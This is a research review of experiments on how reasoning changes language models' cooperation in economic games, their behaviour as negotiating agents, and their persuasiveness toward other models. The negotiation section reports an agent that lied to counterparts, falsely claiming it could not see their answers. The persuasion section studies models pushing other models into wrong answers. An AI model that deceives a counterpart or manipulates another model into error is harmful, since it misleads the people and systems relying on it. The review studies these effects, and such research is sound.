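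As noted earlier, GPT-4o and o1 differ in training as well as reasoning, which complicates comparisons between them. Li and Shirado assume that models from the same family share their foundations, but later training could still have changed how o1 treats other players. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested as the same model with reasoning off and on. With reasoning on, its cooperation fell by 4 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 in the public goods game, although it could have fallen much further. It also gave away 9 fewer points in the dictator game. This stricter comparison therefore still shows less cooperation with reasoning, but not the drops of 75 points or more found in other comparisons.

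DeepSeek-V3's prisoner's dilemma results provide little evidence about whether reasoning reduces cooperation, because its cooperation rate of 3% could hardly be lower. They do show that a model without built-in reasoning can be uncooperative, even on a prompt where GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperate nearly every time.

In both games, the prompt always listed the cooperative choice first, as Option A. Gemini 2.0 Flash's high cooperation may partly reflect a preference for the first option, since it chose Option A in at least 96 of 100 trials in both of these games and in two others where Option A meant punishing another player. Such a preference does not explain GPT-4o's results, because GPT-4o chose Option A in only 13 trials when it meant punishing a partner who had failed to share. The dictator game has no lettered options, and giving still fell there in all four pairs.

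Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked every model to justify its decision, so their experiment has no answer-only condition. They did run one reasoning model, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort.

| o3-mini's reasoning effort | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Contributed 15 or more | Contributed 5 or fewer | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 0% | 7% | 43.7 |
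| Medium | 11.1 | 11% | 0% | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 66% | 30% | 37.0 |

Average contributions were higher with more reasoning, the opposite of what the comparison between models suggests. At high effort, o3-mini mostly contributed nearly everything or nearly nothing. Its payoff also fell below 40 tokens, which is what each player would get if nobody contributed. Punishment could explain the low payoff, since each punishment token takes three tokens from its target and one from the player who assigns it. The ratio of punishments to rewards rose from 0.22 at low effort to 0.88 at high effort.

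### The same model with and without reasoning

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison within models in *The Memory Curse*. They tested seven open-weight models on four games, with copies of the same model playing each other for up to 500 rounds. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If their claims differ, both get the lower amount, but the lower claimant gains 2 points and the higher claimant loses 2. Claiming 5 counts as cooperation. In the trust game, each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect.

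The number of past rounds the players could see also varied, from none to 80. In one condition, the model was instructed to think, state its reasoning briefly and then give its action. In the other, it was instructed to output only the action. The model's weights and the form of the action were the same in both. Every prompt stated a 99% chance of another round and included an instruction to maximise total payoff in the long run.

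The table gives the average cooperation rate across the seven models, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Past rounds shown | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% → 43% | 49% → 14% | 57% → 31% | 3% → 4% | 52% → 23% |
| 2 | 100% → 98% | 75% → 78% | 64% → 74% | 62% → 58% | 75% → 77% |
| 80 | 89% → 87% | 56% → 51% | 57% → 39% | 40% → 23% | 60% → 50% |

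The top row is closest to a one-shot game, because players who cannot see the past cannot reward cooperation or punish defection. Reasoning lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma in all seven models and cut the average by more than half. The payoffs reported for the same runs do not quite match these rates, and imply average cooperation of 23% with reasoning instead of 43%. Either figure supports the claim that reasoning lowers cooperation when players cannot respond to each other.

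When models can see two past rounds, reasoning has almost no effect on cooperation on average, and slightly raises it in two of the four games. When they can see 80 rounds, reasoning lowers cooperation again, by about 10 points on average.

Liu and colleagues emphasise a much larger drop, from the trust game with 80 rounds of history, where Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. This result comes from a table that lists, for each model, the game in which reasoning lowered cooperation the most. In the other three games, the same model cooperated 100% of the time in both conditions. Across all 28 combinations of model and game at this history length, reasoning lowered cooperation in 17 (by more than 10 points in 8), raised it in 4 (by more than 10 points in 2) and made no difference in 7.

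The fall from 100% to 6.9% also overstates how much reasoning changes a single decision, because each defection becomes part of the history that both players see in later rounds. Suppose two players each have a 1% chance of defecting in each round until one of them defects, after which both always defect. Cooperation would last about 50 rounds on average, so the measured cooperation rate over 500 rounds would be about 10%. Two players who never defect would score 100%, so a difference of one percentage point in each decision before the first defection produces a difference of about 90 points in the measured rate.

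Real models can behave somewhat like this. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Akata and colleagues, in which models cooperated in repeated prisoner's dilemmas but often became unforgiving after a defection. Liu and colleagues also ran a more direct test in the trust game. With reasoning on and 80 rounds of history, they replaced all but the latest two rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B then cooperated 97.4% of the time, so this model cooperates almost as often with reasoning as without it when the record is mostly cooperative. A cleaner comparison would show the model identical histories with and without reasoning and count only its next move.

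The answer-only results also vary widely between runs. Llama 4 Scout's average cooperation in the traveler's dilemma with 80 rounds of history was 66.6%, with a standard deviation of 46.9 points across three runs. One run near 0% and two near 100% would produce those figures, so a fourth run could have changed the average a lot. Some of the reasoning results vary almost as much.

Small changes in the number of past rounds shown also had strange effects. Without reasoning, Gemma 3 12B contributed to the public good 0% of the time when it saw two past rounds, 79% when it saw three, and 0% when it saw five. Llama 3.3 70B's rates in the trust game were 100%, 61% and 100% at the same three lengths. With reasoning, Gemma stayed at 71–75% and Llama at 47–51%. The odd values at three rounds are fairly close to these rates, so the models may have reasoned in those runs despite the instruction. Two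 of the other models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, have built-in reasoning that an instruction not to explain does not necessarily turn off.

### Recent models defect either way

In these experiments, the models that cooperated often without reasoning and less with it were mostly released in 2024 and early 2025. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on one-shot versions of the same four games. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected, usually in 100% of their decisions. Gemini 3 Flash did so whether it reasoned first or had to decide without reasoning.

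GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. That 20% is far below the 96% that Li and Shirado measured, although a contributor gets back half of its contribution in both versions. One difference is that *CoopEval* instructed the model to maximise its own points. It also asked for reasoning and used three players instead of four, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of that instruction.

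The stated goal also limits what we can conclude about newer models from these results. A model that defects after an instruction to maximise its own points is following the instruction, and might cooperate if the prompt gave no goal. But GPT-4o received the same instruction and cooperated much more often, so the newer models differ from it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models.

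One-shot games with this kind of prompt are therefore mostly no longer useful for testing whether reasoning lowers cooperation, because cooperation is already almost as low as it can be. To measure the effect in current models, researchers need a situation in which models cooperate at an intermediate rate before reasoning is added.

One such situation is a repeated game. Tewolde and colleagues gave each round an 80% chance of being followed by another and showed the models the last three rounds. The average payoff rose from 0.07 in the one-shot games to 0.59 with repetition, on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. With repetition, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Reasoning therefore did not stop it from benefiting from repetition, though it may not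 have cooperated equally often in both conditions, because a model's payoff also depends on what its opponents do.

### How the stated goal and horizon set the direction

Whether reasoning leads a model to cooperate depends partly on its goal. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, contributing 100 points leaves the contributor 50 points worse off, because half comes back, but the group gains 100 points. Correct reasoning will therefore lead a model to keep its points if it is maximising its own payoff and to contribute if it is maximising the group's total. The prompt didn't specify a goal and said that future interaction was "uncertain", so the model had to assume a goal and judge how likely future interaction was before it could decide.

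The number of expected rounds can reverse the answer even for a selfish player. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, where mutual cooperation pays $3 per round, mutual defection pays $1, and defecting against a cooperator pays $5. Let *δ* be the probability of another round after each one. Suppose the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Always cooperating earns an expected

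3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*)

Defecting from the start earns $5 once and $1 in every later round:

5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2. In a one-shot game *δ* is zero, so reasoning about how to maximise one's own payoff leads to defection. When *δ* is 80%, as in *CoopEval*, or 99%, as used by Liu and colleagues, the same goal favours cooperation with this kind of partner.

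Someone who defects regardless of what happened before is not worth cooperating with, however long the game lasts. This helps explain why telling the models about the 99% chance of another round did not preserve cooperation in *The Memory Curse*. After a long run of defections in the trust game, Gemma 3 12B's reasoning described the opponent as unwavering and concluded that the model should keep defecting. The opponent was a copy of the same model, which could see the same record and may have been drawing the same conclusion.

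The time horizon stated in the prompt can also affect how models respond to different partners. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested small open-weight models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, including some against programmed opponents. The reasoning models tended to pursue immediate payoffs at the expense of lasting cooperation. When the researchers added a brief reminder to maximise total payoff across all rounds, several of these models became more willing to cooperate with partners who cooperated, which shows that they could already reciprocate but the original prompt had not led them to.

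A prompt can give a selfish player an argument for cooperating even in a one-shot game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar, as a percentage, the other player's decision-making was to their own. The instructions still said that each player was trying to maximise its own points. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. Six of those eight always defected when told the similarity was 0% and always cooperated when told it was 100%.

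Many of the models' reasoning texts treat the similarity *s* as the probability that the other player will make the same choice, and assume that it will otherwise defect. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 2 points, mutual defection pays 1, and cooperating against a defector pays 0. The expected payoffs are then

Cooperate: *s* × 2 + (1 − *s*) × 0 = 2*s*

Defect: *s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 1 = 1

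so cooperating is better when *s* is above 50%. Philosophers disagree about whether this argument is sound, because choosing to cooperate does not cause the other player to do the same.

Kundu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash at four levels of reasoning, the lowest of which asked for a decision with no reasoning. At every level, the model defected when the stated similarity was low and cooperated when it was high. More reasoning did not make it less cooperative overall. The main difference was that the switch from defection to cooperation was most gradual at low effort and very sharp at high effort, as the calculation predicts. The experiment tested only one model, with ten responses at each level of similarity. Even if all ten responses are cooperative, the 95% Wilson interval for the underlying cooperation rate extends down to 72%, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

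Changing the payoffs also moved the point at which models switched to cooperating in the expected direction. When the researchers raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 points to 5, the calculated threshold was 20% similarity. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B then cooperated almost every time once similarity reached a point somewhere between 10% and 30%.

Other models reached different conclusions from the same information. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, arguing that defection earns more points whatever the other player does. Claude Haiku 4.5 used both arguments at 80% similarity. In one response, it reasoned that both players would see that defection earns more points, and it defected. In another, it calculated an expected 1.6 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, and it cooperated. Its cooperation rate peaked at this level, at 70%, and fell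 to zero at higher levels of similarity. Whether reasoning lowers cooperation in a model like this depends on which argument the model happens to write.

Cooperation that follows from reasoning is also not always well founded. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the prompt said that the similarity score came from comparing sequences of random coin tosses, which are unrelated to how the other player will choose.

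A lower cooperation rate is not always a worse result. Jung and colleagues measure how much more often a model cooperates with a generous opponent than with an exploitative one. Suppose one model cooperates 90% of the time with both, and another cooperates 80% of the time with the generous opponent and 20% with the exploitative one. If they meet each opponent equally often, their overall cooperation rates are 90% and 50%. The second model cooperates less overall, but it still cooperates with the generous opponent most of the time and is far harder to exploit.

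## What do private reasoning and private notes change in negotiation?

In a negotiation, as in a repeated game, the parties respond to the record of each other's public moves, so private text can change the outcome only by changing what its writer does next. Andric compared agents that kept structured notes, used their provider's reasoning mode, or did neither. Most negotiations ended in agreement when agents kept notes, but none did in the main experiment when they used provider reasoning, even when their moves became much more varied.

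### Five agents and a deadline

Andric based the scenarios on negotiated rulemaking, a US practice in which an agency brings the affected parties together to negotiate a rule before adopting it. In one scenario, a Capital Markets Authority meets a large bank, an investment bank, a trade association and a public interest group to discuss limits on trading by banks. Another uses the same case, but the industry presents a united front. In a third, a grid authority and four other parties negotiate who should lose power first in an electricity emergency.

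The five agents, including the authority, act one at a time for up to 15 turns, so each acts about three times. On its turn, an agent sees the last five turns of the public record and a private brief with its ranked objectives and red lines. It then picks SUPPORT, OPPOSE, CONCEDE, COUNTER or EXIT and adds a short rationale. Every prompt includes a warning that unresolved issues "will be decided by the regulatory authority based on positions taken".

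A fixed rule determines the outcome from the actions in the last ten turns, checking for these endings in order:

- Breakdown, if any agent exits.
- Consensus, if at least 80% of the actions are SUPPORT or CONCEDE and the last full round contains nothing else.
- Compromise, if at least 30% of the actions are CONCEDE and they come from at least two agents.
- Authority decision in the remaining cases, which Andric counts as ending without agreement.

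Three concessions from two agents are therefore enough to count as a compromise. The rule does not use the rationales, so an exchange can count as a compromise even if the agents conceded on incompatible terms.

The template for the condition without notes includes a line of interpretation before the action, so this condition is not strictly answer-only. The notes condition replaces that line with a private monologue and the five-field ledger described earlier. The provider reasoning condition uses the same template as the condition without notes and turns on the model's reasoning mode, at medium effort for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and high effort for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning mode can only be turned on or off.

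Each model negotiated 15 times per scenario in each condition. The table gives the number of runs that ended in agreement.

| Model | No notes, no provider reasoning | Provider reasoning | Five-field notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 45 | No reasoning mode | 32 of 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 25 of 45 |

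Without private notes, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement, including all 135 with provider reasoning. With the notes, 141 of 180 runs reached agreement. The benefit was least consistent for GPT-5.2, which reached agreement in 5 and 7 of 15 runs in the two financial scenarios and in 13 of 15 in the electricity scenario.

Without reasoning, agents almost never agreed, so the experiment could only detect an increase in agreement. It cannot show whether reasoning would make agreement less likely where agents often agree. The deadline warning may also partly explain the low baseline, since telling agents that the authority will rule on "positions taken" gives them a reason to hold firm. But the warning was the same in every condition, so it doesn't explain why the notes made such a difference.

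### Varied moves with the same ending

Provider reasoning did change how some agents negotiated. Andric measured the variety of moves in a run with normalised entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ / log₂ 5

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of turns on which agents chose action *i*, and actions that never occur add nothing to the sum. The score is 0 if every move is the same and 1 if all five actions are equally common. DeepSeek with reasoning averaged 0.54 in the electricity scenario, within the range of the runs with notes (0.38 to 0.63). In 14 of its 15 runs, at least one agent opposed or countered early and later supported or conceded. No two runs followed the same sequence of actions.

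A run can score high without reaching any agreement. For example, a run with ten COUNTER moves, three SUPPORT moves and two OPPOSE moves has an entropy of 0.53, but it has no concessions and far too few SUPPORT moves for a consensus. DeepSeek's 15 runs in the electricity scenario contained 41 SUPPORT moves but only 8 CONCEDE moves, about one for every two runs. A compromise required three concessions in the last ten turns of a single run.

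Andric also read the final turns of these runs to check whether the agents had reached a deal that the action labels missed. In every run, another party was still explicitly rejecting a core demand, most often the utilities' demand to recover their costs.

GPT-5.2 with reasoning, by contrast, chose COUNTER on all 675 turns across the three scenarios. A researcher who measured only the variety of moves would consider DeepSeek a much more realistic negotiator, but neither model reached an agreement in any run.

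### Which part of the notes mattered?

The notes condition gave agents more room to write, a place to reflect, a record that lasted beyond the five visible turns, and headings about the state of the negotiation. Andric tested several of these features separately.

| Condition | Runs ending in agreement |
|---|---|
| No notes, output limit raised from 384 to 1,024 tokens | 0 of 90 |
| DeepSeek's provider reasoning, limit raised from 768 to 1,024 tokens | 2 of 45 |
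| Generic notebooks with five other headings | 0 of 60 |
| Free private reflection | 0 of 15 |
| Ready-made digest of the negotiation | 0 of 15 |
| No notes or provider reasoning, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 | 0 of 60 |
| Five-field notes, at the same three temperatures | 30 of 30 |
| Five-field notes without the vocabulary of concessions | 10 of 10 |

Raising the output limit did not produce agreement without notes. With reasoning, DeepSeek reached agreement in 2 of 45 runs, so the zero in the main experiment does not mean that agreement without notes was impossible. The 95% Wilson interval for this rate is about 1% to 15%, far below the 91% that DeepSeek reached with notes.

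Agents used the generic notebooks to record general state, notes on the process or the form of messages. Like the original notes, these notebooks gave agents a lasting private record, so memory alone doesn't explain the original notes' effect. Free reflection had a small effect on behaviour. Agents softened at least once in 7 of 15 runs, but they chose COUNTER on 209 of 225 turns and conceded only once.

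The ready-made digest reduced variety, and agents that read it chose COUNTER on every turn. Andric concludes that an agent has to write the notes itself, but the digest held less information than the agents' own notes, which could also explain the result.

The original headings mentioned concessions, which might have prompted agents to choose CONCEDE. Removing that vocabulary left the result unchanged, so this explanation is unlikely. Raising the temperature did not help agents without notes, so they were not failing merely because their moves were sampled too predictably.

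Most of these controls used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, often in one scenario. The free reflection and digest conditions had only 15 runs each, which is enough to distinguish near-total failure from the success of the original notes but too few to detect a small benefit.

### Programs that concede under the same rules

An environment in which nobody can agree would produce the same failures. Andric tested this by replacing the language models with simple programs in the first financial scenario. One program conceded more readily as the deadline approached. On turn *t* of 15, its probability of conceding was

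(*t*/15)^β

where β was drawn for each agent from 0.5 to 3. With β = 1, the probability rises from 7% on the first turn to 67% on the tenth. The program switched to support after it had softened twice and seen two softening moves from others.

Groups using this program reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. A version with some random actions reached agreement in 13 runs, as did a mixed group of programs. A program that supported an agreement once it had seen enough softening from others reached one in 7 runs. Agents that always chose COUNTER never reached agreement, nor did agents that mostly waited for someone else to soften before conceding. The waiting agents still softened in 10 of their 15 runs, much like DeepSeek with reasoning.

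The deadline and the rule therefore allow agreement if someone concedes without waiting for the others. But the programs choose actions based on the turn and the other agents' moves, ignoring the objectives and red lines in the briefs, so their success does not show that an agreement would serve the parties better than leaving the decision to the authority.

### The parser can produce the same failure

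Andric's software records OPPOSE when the parser can't find a permitted action, or when the provider returns an error or an empty response. This fallback makes agreement less likely, so a technical problem can look like a failure to negotiate.

In one batch, an outage caused GPT-5.2 to return an error on every turn of the electricity scenario in all three conditions. The record contained only OPPOSE moves and would have shown 15 of 15 runs without agreement in each condition. Andric discarded the batch and reran it, and 13 of the new runs with notes ended in agreement.

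To detect such problems, Andric recorded whether each action came from the model's response or from the software. In the main runs with provider reasoning, the model supplied 91% to 100% of the actions, depending on the model and scenario. As a worst case, Andric recoded all the software's actions as CONCEDE. This would have produced agreement in 5 of DeepSeek's 45 runs and in none of Gemini's or GPT-5.2's.

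With reasoning on, none of GPT-5.2's runs reached agreement, and the parser read all 675 of its actions. Parsing errors therefore cannot explain this result, and it does not depend on recoding.

At Gemini's highest reasoning effort, however, only 58% of actions in the financial scenario and 56% in the electricity scenario came from the model. Entropy rose from 0.10 and 0.06 at medium effort to 0.45 and 0.47, but much of this apparent increase in variety came from the software inserting OPPOSE among the model's COUNTER moves. Worst-case recoding would have changed nearly all the endings, so Andric excluded this effort level from conclusions about behaviour.

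Parsing problems also make it harder to interpret the runs that combined notes with provider reasoning. In the first financial scenario, DeepSeek agreed in 12 of 15 runs with both, close to its 14 with notes alone. GPT-5.2 agreed in none, but 64% of its actions were fallbacks. Gemini agreed in 7, and 21% of its actions were fallbacks. Only DeepSeek's result is reasonably clear evidence that the notes still work when the provider's reasoning is on.

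### A competition winner that prepared before bargaining

The evidence for reasoning seems more favourable in a much larger set of negotiations. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had 278 people write prompts for negotiating agents, then ran 180,098 negotiations between the agents. All agents used GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared prompts. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated with one another in both roles over a chair's price, an employment contract and a rental contract.

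The scoring covered how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much value the two sides created together, the impression the agent left on its counterpart, and the number of messages. The contracts covered several issues, so both agents could gain by conceding on issues they cared less about. A language model rated each counterpart's impression. In a separate check on 228 cases, such ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with those of human negotiators.

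According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the overall winner was an agent called NegoMate. Its prompt required it to write a detailed analysis inside preparation tags before bargaining. The analysis covered the agent's objectives and acceptable price range, the importance of each issue and the other side's likely priorities. The agent then had to summarise its opening position, arguments, planned concessions, target and bottom line. It also had to hide this reasoning from its counterpart.

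NegoMate earned the most points in the contract negotiations, ranked second for the impression it left and third for value created. In one published negotiation over the chair, NegoMate was the seller and set a minimum price of $100 while preparing, although it could sell the chair to a store for $40. The buyer could get a similar chair for $120. They agreed on $100, three quarters of the way from $40 to $120.

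This shows that an agent with a preparation step can perform very well, but it is only weak evidence that the step caused the success. NegoMate's prompt also told the agent to ask the other side for the first price, seek mutual gains and use particular negotiating techniques, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not run the same prompt without the preparation step. Hundreds of negotiations make the agent's average score more precise, but they all test the same prompt. Choosing NegoMate because it won weakens the evidence further, since some feature of the best-performing prompt will always stand out afterwards.

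A direct test would run NegoMate's prompt with and without the preparation against the same opponents. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically test chain-of-thought prompts and other techniques specific to AI. Their main statistical analysis relates outcomes to how much each prompt emphasised warmth and dominance. Those relationships are also correlations, because participants chose what to write and warm prompts could differ from others in ways besides warmth.

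Keeping a scratchpad hidden does not help an agent that repeats its plan in a public message. Another successful agent exploited this by asking counterparts to list their next offers and their "best and final offer", falsely claiming that it would not be able to see the answer. In a published example, a buyer that had opened at $100 listed $120 as its final offer, and the seller immediately accepted that price.

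### Knowing what the other side wants

Preparation should help an agent work out which concessions will matter most to the other side. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* tested whether agents use this information well. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, warranty and interior. The researchers gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked summary of what the other side wanted, and ran 100 trials in each condition. They also recorded the model's private reasoning.

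Informed agents usually described the other side's priorities correctly, with accuracy above 70% by the middle of the negotiation. This is partly because the prompt contained the answers, so the result shows that the agents used the supplied information in their reasoning, not that they discovered it.

Knowing the other side's preferences didn't reliably help an agent. Outcomes were scored from 0, where an agent would be no better off than walking away, to 1, its ideal deal. When only the seller knew the other side's preferences, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The buyer's gain is clear, but the seller's loss is small and could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer's gain was almost the same and the seller's loss was smaller.

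To see how this happened, the researchers compared each change in an offer with the agent's beliefs and its own priorities. They measured concessions to the other side as

*c* = Σ max(0, *d* × Δ)

where *d* is +1 if the agent thinks the other side wants a term to increase and −1 if it thinks they want it to decrease, and Δ is the change in the agent's offer on that term. The sum covers the terms mentioned in its reasoning. They measured the agent's own gain as the average change in its most important terms, counted as positive when the change is in its favour.

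Suppose a seller lowers the price by 0.2 of its possible range because it knows the buyer wants a lower price. Then *c* is (−1) × (−0.2) = 0.2. Suppose also that the seller's two main priorities are a higher price and later delivery. If delivery does not change, the seller's own gain is (−0.2 + 0)/2 = −0.1. If the seller also makes delivery later by 0.4 of its possible range, its gain is (−0.2 + 0.4)/2 = +0.1. A good trade combines a concession with a gain of this kind.

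On turns when agents made concessions, they usually gained almost nothing or lost value. Sellers were especially likely to give buyers what they wanted without getting enough in return, even though the prompt told informed agents to demand something in exchange and keep as much value as possible for themselves. Final prices also depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much the two sides cared about price.

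### Templates and longer procedures

The researchers then made agents plan a trade before each message. Agents filled in a template with what they would concede, what they would demand in return, and how they would combine the two. The template covered only the current turn, unlike Andric's notes. The model was already using its built-in reasoning in every condition.

The template did not make deals more efficient. One published exchange shows how two reasonable plans can work against each other. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller responded by adding accessories and asking to reduce the allowance to $5,000. Each offer combined a concession with a demand, but the seller's demand conflicted with the buyer's.

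This result is consistent with the success of Andric's notes, because the two experiments had different things left to improve. Without extra information or a template, the car negotiators already reached a deal in 87% to 95% of trials, so mainly the quality of the trades could improve. Their prompts repeatedly encouraged them to agree and told them that any deal better than walking away was worth accepting. In Andric's scenarios, agents hardly ever agreed without notes, and the prompt gave them the prospect of a decision by the authority instead.

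In the earlier *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave models "workflows", complete procedures that divide a strategic decision into steps based on game theory. In simple games, these steps include looking for an action that is best whatever the other player does, or working backwards from the possible endings. In negotiations where agents did not know how much the other side valued each item, the workflow had them update their estimates as offers and replies arrived.

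For example, suppose an agent thinks the other side is equally likely to prefer books or balls. The other side rejects an offer consisting mainly of balls. If it would reject that offer 80% of the time when it prefers books and 20% of the time when it prefers balls, the probability that it prefers books becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

The next offer can then include more books. The workflow also checks whether each side would prefer the other's share and whether a different division could make one side better off without hurting the other.

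Hua and colleagues report that their workflows helped models reach nearly optimal divisions and made them harder to exploit. They tested models including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all much older than the current leading models. A workflow supplies a method as well as space to reason, so its success does not show that a model given only an empty scratchpad would find the same method. Hua and colleagues also point out that adopting a workflow is a strategic decision, because its benefit to an agent can depend on whether the other side adopts one too.

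### Better deals, more deals and more human behaviour

A reasoning step can increase the number of agreements while making each one less valuable to the agent. Warmth showed the same pattern in the competition's contract negotiations. Warm agents earned more points overall than colder agents because they reached more deals, but they earned fewer when only completed deals counted. An agent that failed to reach a deal received 500 points.

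Suppose a warm agent earns 2,000 points per deal and agrees 80% of the time, while a tougher agent earns 2,200 points per deal and agrees 60% of the time. Their average scores are

Warm: 0.80 × 2,000 + 0.20 × 500 = 1,700

Tough: 0.60 × 2,200 + 0.40 × 500 = 1,520

A researcher who looked only at completed deals would prefer the tougher agent, even though it earns less overall.

The same issue affects the trade template in the car negotiations. The published scores are averages over completed deals. The table also shows the scores with failed negotiations counted as 0, the value of walking away. In these trials, each agent knew the other's preferences.

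| Measure | No template | Trade template |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 87% | 80% |
| Buyer's score, completed deals | 0.725 | 0.696 |
| Seller's score, completed deals | 0.440 | 0.463 |
| Buyer's score, all negotiations | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Seller's score, all negotiations | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The template appears to help sellers slightly if failed negotiations are excluded but not if they are counted, so the choice of measure can change the conclusion. The differences in the deal rate and the seller's score are small enough to be due to chance and do not establish that the template harms sellers.

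The notes greatly increased agreement in Andric's experiment, but the experiment had no numerical payoffs for judging the deals. An agent could reach a compromise by giving up a red line in its brief. Andric suggests testing the same models in NegotiationArena, the set of bargaining games described at the start of the report, where researchers can calculate each side's payoff. Its tagged message format includes private reasoning in every turn, so researchers would need to add a version without the reasoning to measure its effect.

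Andric had a different goal, which was to find out whether models could stand in for people in simulations, where some negotiations should succeed and others fail. Andric cites research in which people rejected about 16% of offers in ultimatum games, where rejecting a proposed split leaves both players with nothing. Real negotiated rulemaking reached full consensus in about a third of proceedings. These settings differ too much from Andric's scenarios to provide a target rate, but they make it implausible that nearly every negotiation between people would end the same way.

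By this standard, both the agents without notes and Gemini with notes performed poorly. Notes changed Gemini's results from almost always failing to compromising in 42 of 45 runs. GPT-5.2 with notes produced a more even mix of outcomes in the two financial scenarios, but a plausible mix doesn't show that the agents reached those outcomes as people would.

*LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models directly with human negotiators. The people adapted smoothly to the situation and the other side's position, while the models tended to fix on the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible, regardless of how much bargaining power they had. A model that keeps insisting on the lowest price the seller would accept may do well for its owner but be a poor substitute for a human buyer in a simulation.

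## What does reasoning change in tests of persuasion?

A persuader's reasoning can stay private, like the notes in the negotiations, or become part of the message the persuadee reads. The persuadee may also reason before deciding whether to change its answer.

Zhao and colleagues measured these effects separately, using language models as both persuaders and persuadees. Reasoning made persuadees somewhat harder to persuade, but private reasoning did not reliably make persuaders' messages more effective. Sharing the reasoning text greatly increased persuasion, though meaningless text of the same length had nearly as large an effect.

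### Persuading a model to give a wrong answer

The experiment used seven models. Three of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B, ran with their thinking mode both on and off, which made ten persuaders and ten persuadees. According to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), Qwen3's two modes share the same weights, and the prompt for the "off" mode differs only by an empty thinking block. Differences in training therefore cannot explain a gap between Qwen3's two modes.

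The main task used MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. Zhao and colleagues rearranged each question's options so that the right answer was A, then told the persuader to assume that D was true and explain why it made sense. The persuadee then saw the question and the message, and replied with a single letter. The persuasion rate was the share of these second answers that matched the persuader's target, counting only questions that the persuadee had first answered correctly. Every successful persuasion in this task is therefore a new mistake, so a low rate is good. But a persuadee that ignored all messages, including correct ones, would also get a perfect score.

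A second task used 1,000 debatable claims, which the persuadee could support, oppose or be neutral about. The target stance was always one step from the starting stance, so a persuadee that began by supporting a claim had to become neutral to count as persuaded. If it switched to opposing the claim, it counted as "other". A very strong message could therefore lower the persuasion rate.

### Hidden and shared reasoning

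The table gives the results for the exam questions.

| What changed | Change in persuasion rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as persuader: private thinking on | −8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B as persuader: private thinking on | −2.4 |
| Hunyuan-7B as persuader: private thinking on | +1.7 |
| Persuader's thinking text sent with the message | +21.1 on average |
| Persuadee's thinking on, persuader's thinking text held back | −3.4 on average |
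| Persuadee's thinking on, persuader's thinking text sent | −10.4 on average |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that private thinking sometimes hurt persuaders because it led them to write messages with conflicting points. This is plausible for this task because a model that thinks about an exam question may realize that the answer it has to defend is wrong. Private thinking might help more when the persuader argues for something true, but the exam questions did not test this.

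The fourth row compares the same thinking persuaders with their thinking text shared or withheld, so it isolates the effect of sharing. Comparing a persuader that does not think with one that thinks aloud would mix this effect with the effect of private thinking, and a researcher would probably credit both to better reasoning. The shared text also differs between models because some providers return only a summary.

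### Filler text in place of reasoning

To find out why sharing helped, Zhao and colleagues kept the persuader's message and replaced the thinking text sent with it. They tested this on one pair of models, in which Hunyuan-7B tried to persuade Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without built-in reasoning.

| Text sent with the message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
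| Padding tokens, same length | 62.3% |
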